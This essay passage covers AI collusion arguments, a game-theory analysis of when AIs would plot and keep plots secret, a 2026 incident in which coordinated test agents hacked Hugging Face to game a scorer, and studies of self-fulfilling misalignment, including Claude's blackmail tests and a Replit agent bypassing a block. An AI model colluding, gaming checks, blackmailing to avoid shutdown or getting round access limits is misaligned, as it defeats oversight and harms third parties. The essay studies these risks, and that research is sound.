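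By this point Drexler and Yudkowsky disagreed less about collusion than about how much protection the weaker systems could provide. Drexler had the stronger case in the original dispute, since Yudkowsky conceded that exceptions exist. But as one reader told Drexler, a safe arrangement helps in practice only if developers find it and have good reason to think it will work.

Drexler had also argued that language models didn't fit Yudkowsky's picture, because they predict text and need not pursue goals. This argument was stronger in 2022 than it is now, because companies now sell AI agents that do pursue goals.

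Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, disputed Yudkowsky's argument on different grounds. He said that if AIs have more or less random goals, they have no more reason to side with one another than with us, provided that we still have some power. Two AIs that wanted to remake the universe in different ways would be rivals, and any alliance between them would last only until one was strong enough to betray the other. Cannell expected that at least some AIs would partly share human aims, and that these would tend to band together, much as the Allies did in the Second World War. Another reader objected that the Allies are an awkward example of shared values, because the Soviet Union was responsible for much of the victory in Europe.

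### What would two rival AIs gain by cooperating?

Another commenter, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, treated the argument with Cannell as a game. In the game, people are about to switch off two AIs, which can prevent this only by working together. If they succeed, they toss a coin for control of the world. The table gives the value of each outcome to the first AI.

| Outcome | The AIs are indifferent to each other | The AIs are enemies |
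|---|---|---|
| First AI gets control | 1 | 1 |
| Second AI gets control | 0 | −1 |
| People switch both off | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss for control | 0.5 | 0 |

The last row is the average of the first two:

indifferent: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

enemies: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

AIs that are indifferent to each other prefer the coin toss for control to being switched off, and would still prefer it if their chance of control were only 1 per cent. AIs that are enemies gain nothing from the coin toss on average, so even a small disadvantage to cooperating would deter them.

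AIs with different goals are usually closer to the indifferent case. If one wants to fill the universe with paperclips and the other with postage stamps, the paperclip AI would prefer to win, but a universe full of stamps is no worse for it than being switched off. Yudkowsky said the AIs' goals don't have to be similar, as long as they aren't opposites. Cannell called the contest zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss, but he was wrong about this version of the game.

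Cannell replied that he had imagined people as a third player, not as the ones controlling the switch. Either AI could join them against the other. It would have no preference between allying with people and allying with the other AI if both gave it the same chance of control.

People would be unlikely to offer an AI a half share in the world, but they could let it carry on with its work. Suppose carrying on is worth 0.2 to each AI, control of the world is worth 1, and a plot would succeed 30 per cent of the time. An AI that joins the plot has half that chance, 15 per cent, of ending up in control. Joining is therefore worth 0.15, which is less than the 0.2 from staying loyal. If the plot's chance of success rises above 40 per cent, joining becomes the better choice.

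The first version of the game makes collusion look almost unavoidable because it assumes that everything except control is worth 0 to the AI. Such an AI gets nothing from obedience, so it loses nothing if a rebellion fails. An AI whose training made it value its ordinary work would need much better odds of success before it rebelled, but those odds may improve as the systems become more capable.

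### Keeping a plot secret

A plot can fail even if everyone in it would benefit, because one member may inform on the others. Suppose each member has a 5 per cent chance of informing, whatever the others do. The chance that a plot of *n* members stays secret is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 90 per cent for two members and 36 per cent for twenty.

| Plotters | Chance of secrecy if each decides independently | Chance if all decide identically |
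|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 95% |

A conspiracy of hundreds of millions of independent plotters would be hopeless, which is why people are right to doubt most stories about enormous human conspiracies.

The calculation works only if the plotters decide independently. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so an argument that persuades one copy to keep quiet will probably persuade the next. In the extreme case, all the copies make the same choice, and a plot of any size has the same 95 per cent chance of secrecy as a plot of one. For real copies, the chance falls somewhere between the two columns, because they see different information and their answers vary partly at random.

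This can also work in people's favour. If developers train a model that reliably reports wrongdoing, every copy is likely to do so. But a mistake in training also affects every copy, so a developer who runs a million of them can't count on a few having better characters than the rest.

Drexler accepted that copies might collude and said that, for some purposes, people should treat many copies as a single source of information. Ten charities repeating what one donor told them are likewise a single source. Another commenter pointed out that a larger group can make a plot easier as well as expose it. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large one can more easily gather enough supporters for a coup.

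### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents acted together against the wishes of the people who ran them. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could break into software. It gave them separate tasks and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

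OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), covers events up to 13 July. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. Some became organisers and assigned work to others. Over several days, the agents built tools and ran experiments that the investigators thought a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have managed. On 11 July they got deep into Hugging Face's systems and reached private records.

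About 500 of the 1,200 agents did not join the attack, but many of them seem not to have been active on the board at the time, so they did not necessarily refuse. Of the 533 agents already established there when the attack began, over 90 per cent took part, some perhaps only briefly. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that decided to stay out entirely because it recognised the activity as malicious. A reader of the investigation's LessWrong version asked for the agent's name so that people could honour and remember it.

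The agents were trying to pass their test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. They believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had reached their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face hoping to find out how it worked. OpenAI had not set up this check. The investigators used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group.

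The agents' written reasoning shows that they often knew the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway, writing "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another asked the board whether it could email a researcher to ask for access to some data. A fellow agent vetoed this as manipulation, though both were using a computer that the group had broken into. The investigators found that ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did.

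If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 5 per cent chance of informing a person, at least one would almost certainly have done so. Yet the investigators found only three to six that considered it, and none that did it. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the attack were instances of the same experimental model, so their decisions were far from independent. They also had no obvious way to report what they saw. One remarked that there was no user to notify, and others thought it wasn't their job or treated the board as the proper authority. They hadn't agreed to keep the attack secret, and most showed little interest in hiding from people.

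The agents' behavior doesn't fit any of the three positions from 2022 very well. They cooperated as readily as Yudkowsky expected, but they were much weaker than the superintelligences he had in mind, and they hardly ever bargained. They shared discoveries freely, and some gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn something. An OpenAI researcher suggested that earlier training to work with other agents might explain this. Cannell was writing about AIs with conflicting goals, whereas these agents all had much the same goal. Their behavior doesn't contradict Drexler's claim that some groups won't collude, because they were similar and in constant communication, and he had said both conditions would help collusion.

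The commenter who expected plotting to leave evidence was partly right. Investigators could read the agents' messages and reasoning. But the messages were so terse that the investigators often couldn't interpret them without a lot of context, while other agents seemed to understand them immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models. Hugging Face shut out the last attackers on 13 July, after most had already stopped running.

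### From cheating on a test to extinction

This incident showed that AI systems can collude on a large scale. A common problem and a way to talk were enough for the agents to do so without a human organiser, a shared hatred of humanity or a secret plan made in advance. One of the investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post the same week.

A reader of that post suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do that. This explanation fits most of what the investigators found. It also describes the behavior we would expect, on a small scale, if the argument that AI could cause extinction is correct.

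The agents' aims still fell far short of taking over the world. They tried to fool a scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. An agent that gets a passing mark has no further use for the hacked computers. To cause human extinction, AI systems would need much greater abilities and a goal that people permanently stand in the way of.

Some of the agents also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs. One decided that its prospects were already close to zero, so sacrificing itself was rational. This counts against the idea that every capable AI will resist being switched off. But threatening to switch agents off would do little to deter those that put the group first.

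The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of which closely matched questions METR had already suggested for such investigations. The agreement did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates, which excluded the days after 13 July, when agents broke into more of the company's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, and a reader on LessWrong criticised the company for demanding such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. An AI safety organisation has a reason to make an incident like this sound alarming, but the investigators admitted they had been aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again.

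Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI to read most of the evidence, because there were over a thousand records and many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out, partly because reading so much about agents that colluded might have made it more likely to collude.

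## Can stories about AI conspiracies in training data make models act them out?

If reading about collusion can make a model more likely to collude, the effect could be far larger in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict a very large body of text. That text includes decades of science fiction about treacherous machines and many forum posts about how an AI might deceive its makers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that text describing AI as dangerous makes models trained on it behave more dangerously.

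### How a model could learn to play the villain

During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in a passage. To do this well, it has to learn how different kinds of text usually continue. In stories that begin with a computer finding out that its engineers want to switch it off, the computer often fights back. If it did so in 60 out of 100 such stories, a model that had learned this pattern exactly would continue a new story of the same kind with a fight about 60 per cent of the time.

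A company that sells an assistant puts the model in a similar position. The company places text before the conversation to indicate that an AI is about to speak, and the model writes what such an AI would probably say. Post-training, the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant with chosen behaviour, makes the model portray this particular AI as polite and helpful. But post-training covers only some situations, and in others the model may revert to how AIs usually behave in its training text.

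Text other than stories can also shape how a model acts. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a model trained on statements such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When someone told the model that it was Latent's AI, it replied in German. Similarly, a model trained on an essay saying that AIs resist being switched off might resist being switched off itself.

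### From Gwern's story to Bing's chatbot

In March 2022 the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who runs Gwern.net, published a short story called "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World". In it, a program in training reads an old web page warning that a powerful AI might behave well at first and later turn on people. The evil AI on the page is called Clippy. The program works out in detail what Clippy would do, begins to wonder whether it is Clippy, and takes over the world in case it is. The story is itself online, so later models can be trained on it.

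Another pseudonymous writer, Janus, gave the idea a more general form that September in the essay "Simulators". Janus argued that a language model differs from the characters it plays, much as the laws of physics differ from the objects they govern. The same model can write the words of a saint or a murderer, depending on how the text begins. This was partly reassuring, because a model that only predicts text need not have aims of its own. The argument also meant that a treacherous character could appear whenever the preceding text made one likely.

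In February 2023 Microsoft gave its search engine Bing a chatbot that sometimes called itself Sydney. The chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, and it threatened other users. Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on science-fiction novels in which an AI seduces a person. Some people in AI safety called the chatbot misaligned, since Microsoft hadn't intended this behaviour. Both could be right, because a chatbot that copies a character from a novel is still doing something its makers didn't want. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, which helped, but finding out where the behaviour had come from would have required training the model again without the novels.

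Alex Turner, who produced formal results on why machines might avoid being switched off, posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), he argued that training a powerful model to predict a blog post about powerful models having bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. He wanted researchers to measure the effect and compare remedies in small models, and AI companies to try the best remedies at full scale. He told Transformer that the idea was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

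Turner had noticed that models often misbehave in just the ways people had predicted online. Those people may simply have been right, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

Turner also cited a method that estimates which training passages most influenced a model's answer. When a model wrote that it would prefer to keep running, the most influential passage was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A commenter on Turner's post found that the second most influential passage, which Turner hadn't quoted, was about a man close to dying of thirst who meets a snake. If models can learn about self-preservation from stories about people, removing every story about an evil computer from the training data won't stop them from learning it.

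### Training models on documents about cheating

Anthropic had already tested a narrow version of the hypothesis. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. They had an AI write two sets of documents, one saying that Claude often reward hacks and the other that it never does. The documents discussed the behaviour but contained no examples of it. They then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other, and tested them on tasks where reward hacking could earn a high score.

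In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent after the documents about cheating, and fell to 3.5 per cent after the documents about honesty. In a separate model, Haiku, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent after the documents about cheating, and fell to 2.9 per cent after those about honesty. One of the other models showed no increase after the documents about cheating, and the team didn't know why.

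Serious cheating stayed very rare. In some programming tasks, a model could replace the test that graded its work with one that always passed. Haiku tried this in 2 of 10,000 cases without the documents and in 9 of 10,000 after training on documents about cheating.

The team then applied several kinds of post-training closer to what Anthropic uses for its products. All of them ended the attempts to replace the test, and all but one removed the extra deception the documents had caused. Slight increases in ordinary reward hacking remained, though some were too small to be sure of.

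Another experiment suggests that the documents can still influence a model after training has mostly removed the behaviour. Training left some models with hardly any reasoning about how to maximise their reward. When the team later rewarded them for cheating, all of them cheated more, but those that had earlier been trained on documents about Claude cheating reasoned about reward far more often than the others. Hu and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they used a very large amount of text on a single subject, up to 150 million tokens (words or word fragments).

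Training text may also affect how one fault in a model leads to others. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes models that learn to reward hack and then become misaligned in unrelated ways. It suggests this happens because pretraining has taught the models to associate cheating with misalignment. When researchers added a single line to the model's instructions during training, saying that reward hacking was acceptable, the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still reward hacked more than 99 per cent of the time. This result is hard to explain unless what the model associates with cheating matters as well as the cheating itself.

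The clearest case outside a planned experiment occurred during the training of Claude 4. Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from one of the company's earlier studies, probably because transcripts of that study were online. According to Transformer, Anthropic had to take extra measures to remove the deception. An early version of the model even mentioned Jones Foods, a chicken company from the study's fictional scenario, and a detail that specific almost certainly came from the study.

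### The first controlled study

Hu's team trained models on added documents after pretraining, while *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the pretraining text itself. The paper compared four main models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), which is small by current standards. Each model cost about $35,000 to train from scratch.

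One model learned from ordinary web text. The team filtered most discussion of AI out of another model's text, along with passages about sinister non-human minds. The other two learned from ordinary text plus many AI-written documents, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one model's documents, AIs in high-stakes situations misbehaved, while in the other's they considered misbehaving and decided against it. The documents included news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and science fiction passages.

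The team measured misalignment with 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the percentage of questions on which a model picked the bad action, averaged over eight ways of presenting the question. A model guessing at random would score 50 per cent.

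The added documents described situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Text about AI | Pretrained model, main questions | Pretrained model, held-back questions | After post-training, main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
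| Misbehaving AI added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Misbehaving AI added late | 67–74% | 60–68% | 42–43% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Well-behaved AI added late | 1–6% | 1–4% | 9–14% |

The ranges cover two ways of adding documents late, one during roughly the last tenth of pretraining and one in a short extra stage afterwards. For the last column, the team told each model it was a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

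Text about well-behaved AI had the most striking effect, cutting misalignment from 45 to 9 per cent. The rate on the held-back questions fell almost as far, so the model hadn't just memorised answers. But those questions had the same format and came from similar writing about AI safety, so they were only a limited test of whether the effect extends to different situations.

Removing most discussion of AI reduced the rate from 45 to 31 per cent. This comparison is the most informative about existing models, because it concerns text that people actually wrote. But the filter flagged about 9 per cent of the pretraining text and removed passages about good AIs along with those about bad ones, so we can't tell from it which passages raised the rate.

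The result for added text about misbehaving AI is less clear. When the team spread the documents throughout pretraining, the rate of bad choices rose only from 45 to 51 per cent on the main questions and not at all on the others. Random guessing would give about 50 per cent. The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose whichever answer came first, which pushes its score towards 50 per cent, so some of its 45 per cent may reflect that tendency more than a preference for the bad action. But guessing can't explain why the models that saw the documents late chose the bad action in about two-thirds to three-quarters of cases.

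The study's oddest result was that, after post-training, documents about misbehaving AI could help or harm depending on when a model saw them. The team trained every model on the same 2.15 million conversations, then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model that had seen the documents throughout pretraining ended up at 21 per cent, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on ordinary text. Models that saw them late stayed higher, at 42 to 43 per cent. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if a model has learned about it early.

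In a separate test, the team added thousands of out-of-copyright stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories were a far less effective remedy than the documents about specific dilemmas. Much of their text is plot and scenery, and such small models may be unable to apply a story's lesson to a question about power. The dilemma documents also resembled the test much more closely. The study is limited as evidence that science fiction corrupts AI, because the text with the largest effects mostly explained directly what AIs do and why.

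The team tested the models only on multiple-choice questions, without giving them tools or a job to do. It trained each version once, so it couldn't measure how much the scores would vary by chance. Adding good text also didn't stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after later training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour.

### Does ordinary post-training make the effect fade?

Before this study came out, the AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* had argued that the effect would rarely matter. The group had been accused of causing the effect by writing AI 2027, a detailed scenario about misaligned superintelligence, and some readers told it to stop publishing such things in case an AI acted them out. Tice and colleagues later based the question about designing a successor on a passage from AI 2027.

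The group thinks post-training shapes an AI's values much more than pretraining does. Claude's training data includes plenty about the Terminator, but Claude doesn't behave like him. It shows concern for animal welfare, as Anthropic's staff do, although most people who write on the internet care less about it and most fictional robots show no interest in it. The group also expects companies to spend a growing share of computing power on rewarding AIs for solving hard problems. That could teach an AI to treat rules as obstacles, whatever text it was trained on. At the software company Replit, an AI agent edited a file it had been told not to edit. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change.

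The AI Futures Project points out that in the Anthropic experiment, Hu's team made the documents unusually prominent by training on them separately after pretraining, and that even simple post-training then removed most of the effect. The group concludes that the prophecy fulfils itself only when the text is extremely prominent and little later training counteracts it.

The study by Tice and colleagues weakens the first of these conditions. Their filter removed discussion of AI that was ordinary web text, scattered through everything else, and the model trained without it still did better. So text doesn't have to be prominent to have some effect. Prominence does matter, because the added documents did the most harm when they came late, even though there were only about a tenth as many of them.

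The second condition holds up better. Removing discussion of AI made a difference of 14 percentage points before post-training and 4 to 10 points afterwards, depending on the instructions the models received. That is a large reduction, especially since the safety examples in this post-training were mostly about people misusing AI, not about AIs deceiving people or seeking power. Post-training aimed at those behaviors would probably have reduced the difference further.

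Another comparison in the study supports the AI Futures Project. The team gave its questions to three public models of about the same size, none of which had been trained on the special documents. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, picked the bad action 8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the team's model that was trained on documents about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining. With fewer instructions, OLMo 2 picked it 17 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent for the team's model. The comparison is rough because the public models differ from the team's own in many ways, but it suggests that a developer can get a low score without changing what its training data says about AI.

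The group was probably right, too, that "anything we write is a drop in the ocean". Tice and colleagues generated nearly 15 million documents to get their results, and one more scenario on a website would hardly change the total. Text that names a particular model may be an exception. Claude 4 imitated a study about Claude, and the AI Futures Project mentions an expert who considered that kind of writing more concerning than stories about AI in general.

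### Anthropic blames the internet for the blackmail

The best-known misbehaviour of this kind is the blackmail in Anthropic's 2025 test of Claude Opus 4. According to Fortune (2025), the testers left the model only two real options, to accept being replaced or to try blackmail. In that setting, a model trained on fiction might well treat the affair mentioned in the engineer's emails as part of a plot.

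On 8 May 2026 Anthropic said the original source of Claude's blackmail threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats*. The company added that its post-training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

The technical report is more cautious. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the training had mostly failed to cover it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used ordinary conversations, while the blackmail test let the model act through tools such as email. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI to do, an expectation it had "most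 likely" learned from science fiction.

They had some evidence for this from a related test about sabotaging research, in which Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This difference makes sense if post-training had taught the model how Claude behaves without changing what it expected of other AIs. But it misbehaved fairly often under its own name too.

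The team also had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. Training on these stories reduced misbehaviour, even though they weren't about blackmail. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. Fiction worked much better here than for Tice and colleagues, perhaps because Anthropic's models are more capable and can learn more from a story. In further tests, models that started out better behaved stayed better behaved than the others while Anthropic trained them to be harmless.

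These experiments show that good stories can reduce blackmail. To show that bad stories caused it, Anthropic would have had to pretrain a similar model without them and see whether it still blackmailed. The 65 per cent blackmail rate could equally have come from thrillers about human blackmailers, or from the model working out that blackmail was the only way to stay switched on.

An earlier finding is also some evidence against the idea that Claude was just playing a part. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, researchers told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. It misbehaved more when it said the situation was real. A model that thought it was writing fiction should have had little reason to behave better when it said it was in a test. But Claude may have learned to behave well in tests, and what a model writes about its situation isn't always a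 reliable guide to why it acts.

Anthropic had something to gain from tracing an embarrassing behaviour to other people's writing. But it also admitted that its own training had failed to correct the problem, and published experiments that other researchers can try to repeat.

Its other results support the view that post-training matters more, because they show misbehaviour falling without any change to what the model had read about AI in pretraining. Training Claude Sonnet 4 to refuse in situations similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained why refusing was right, the rate fell to 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations in which Claude advised people on their own ethical dilemmas produced the same improvement.

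Anthropic says every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 scored up to 96 per cent. However, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on similar situations, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more often than later models in situations less like those in its training.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes more recent failures, in which models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers. Evil computers in films don't coach whistleblowers, so stories about them probably don't explain all of these failures. The idea that such stories influence models has still remained popular. *Better Bedtime Stories for AI* (Finn, November 2026) called for people to improve the "imagination diet" of AI models, which were trained on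 thousands of frightening stories about AI.

### Does this make the warnings less believable?

If writing about misbehaviour helps to cause it, the misbehaviour is weaker evidence that the writers understood AI. Suppose someone gives a 20 per cent chance to the theory that training an AI to pursue goals is enough to make it resist being switched off. If the theory is true, a test has an 80 per cent chance of finding resistance. If it is false and the AI was not trained on text about machines resisting, the chance is 10 per cent. Finding resistance in an AI without that training should raise confidence in the theory from 20 to 67 per cent.

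Now suppose the AI has read so many stories about rebellious machines that the test has a 60 per cent chance of finding resistance even if the theory is false. The same result should then raise confidence in the theory only to 25 per cent. The real numbers are unknown, but that possibility is a good reason to treat the blackmail test as weaker evidence that capable systems will seek power for their own purposes.

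If a model learned harmful behavior from stories, that is no reason to trust it. A company deciding whether to let an AI read its email needs to know whether the AI might blackmail someone, and that risk is the same whether the AI got the idea from a novel or worked it out alone.

How much this matters for extinction depends on whether stories cause the behaviour or only make it appear sooner. If they cause it, models trained without them would never behave this way, and developers could remove the risk by changing the training data. If they only make it appear sooner, more capable models would develop it anyway, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any goal. A science-fiction writer commented under the Transformer article that machines in fiction often turn on people for the same reasons that real ones might.

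Some misbehaviour doesn't need stories. The 1998 bicycle program rode in circles although it wasn't trained on any text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, which looks more like a result of rewarding success than of training on stories about robot uprisings. It is more plausible that stories made models more likely to use blackmail to avoid being shut down.

Replying to a post by Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, Raemon agreed that text about deceptive AI could make near-term models more deceptive. But Raemon expected systems with superhuman abilities to rediscover deception even if nobody had written about it. Turner replied that this missed his point, because a model can know about deception without being inclined to deceive. An accountant who has studied fraud, for example, isn't necessarily more likely to commit it.

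It is hard to say whether that difference would last. Training that rewards success above all else might push every model towards the same behaviour, whatever its earlier training data contained. Researchers could test this by training two highly capable models, one with the stories and one without, then rewarding both for solving hard problems over a long period and comparing their behaviour. Tice and colleagues did not include that kind of training in their study.

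If stories only make the risk appear sooner, removing them from the training data could prevent the early failures that Carlsmith expected people to learn from. A model that had read nothing about treachery might seem safe until it was capable enough to think of the idea on its own.

All these experiments tested one model at a time, so they provide little evidence about conspiracies. Stories might matter more for groups, because an AI that expects other AIs to rebel has more reason to join them, and copies trained on the same text would share that expectation. Drexler hoped to prevent collusion by using AIs with different histories, but that would work less well if they were all trained on the same stories.

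### Should people stop writing about dangerous AI?

*Consider keeping your threat models private* concludes from Anthropic's reward-hacking experiment that publishing detailed accounts of how AI might cause harm could make that harm more likely. When Anthropic explained the blackmail, Elon Musk asked, "So it was Yud's fault?", meaning Yudkowsky. *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail people from "evil" AI stories online* (Thubron, 2026) notes that Musk then added, "Maybe me too."

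HAL 9000 appeared in cinemas in 1968, before Yudkowsky was born, so he can't have been responsible for it. Another commenter on TurnTrout's post pointed out that once such a film exists, staying quiet no longer keeps training text free of misaligned AI. Somebody then has to tell developers that the text may be harmful, which means writing about the subject.

Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, worried that people would use Turner's idea as a "cheap rhetorical cudgel" against anyone who warned about AI, and asked him to add a disclaimer. Turner at first refused, then added one telling readers to intervene on AI training rather than on human conversations. Tice and colleagues' results support that advice, because adding text about well-behaved AI worked better than removing discussion of AI. Developers can therefore reduce the problem without asking anyone to stop talking about AI.

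The case for keeping some technical details out of training text is stronger. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the test as a test less than 10 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 4.5 did so more than 80 per cent of the time. Redwood thought this was probably because the newer model's training had included similar tests. Alek Westover, who works there, told Transformer that models not trained on text about security measures would have to work out how to get round them, and would be more likely to make mistakes that people could catch.
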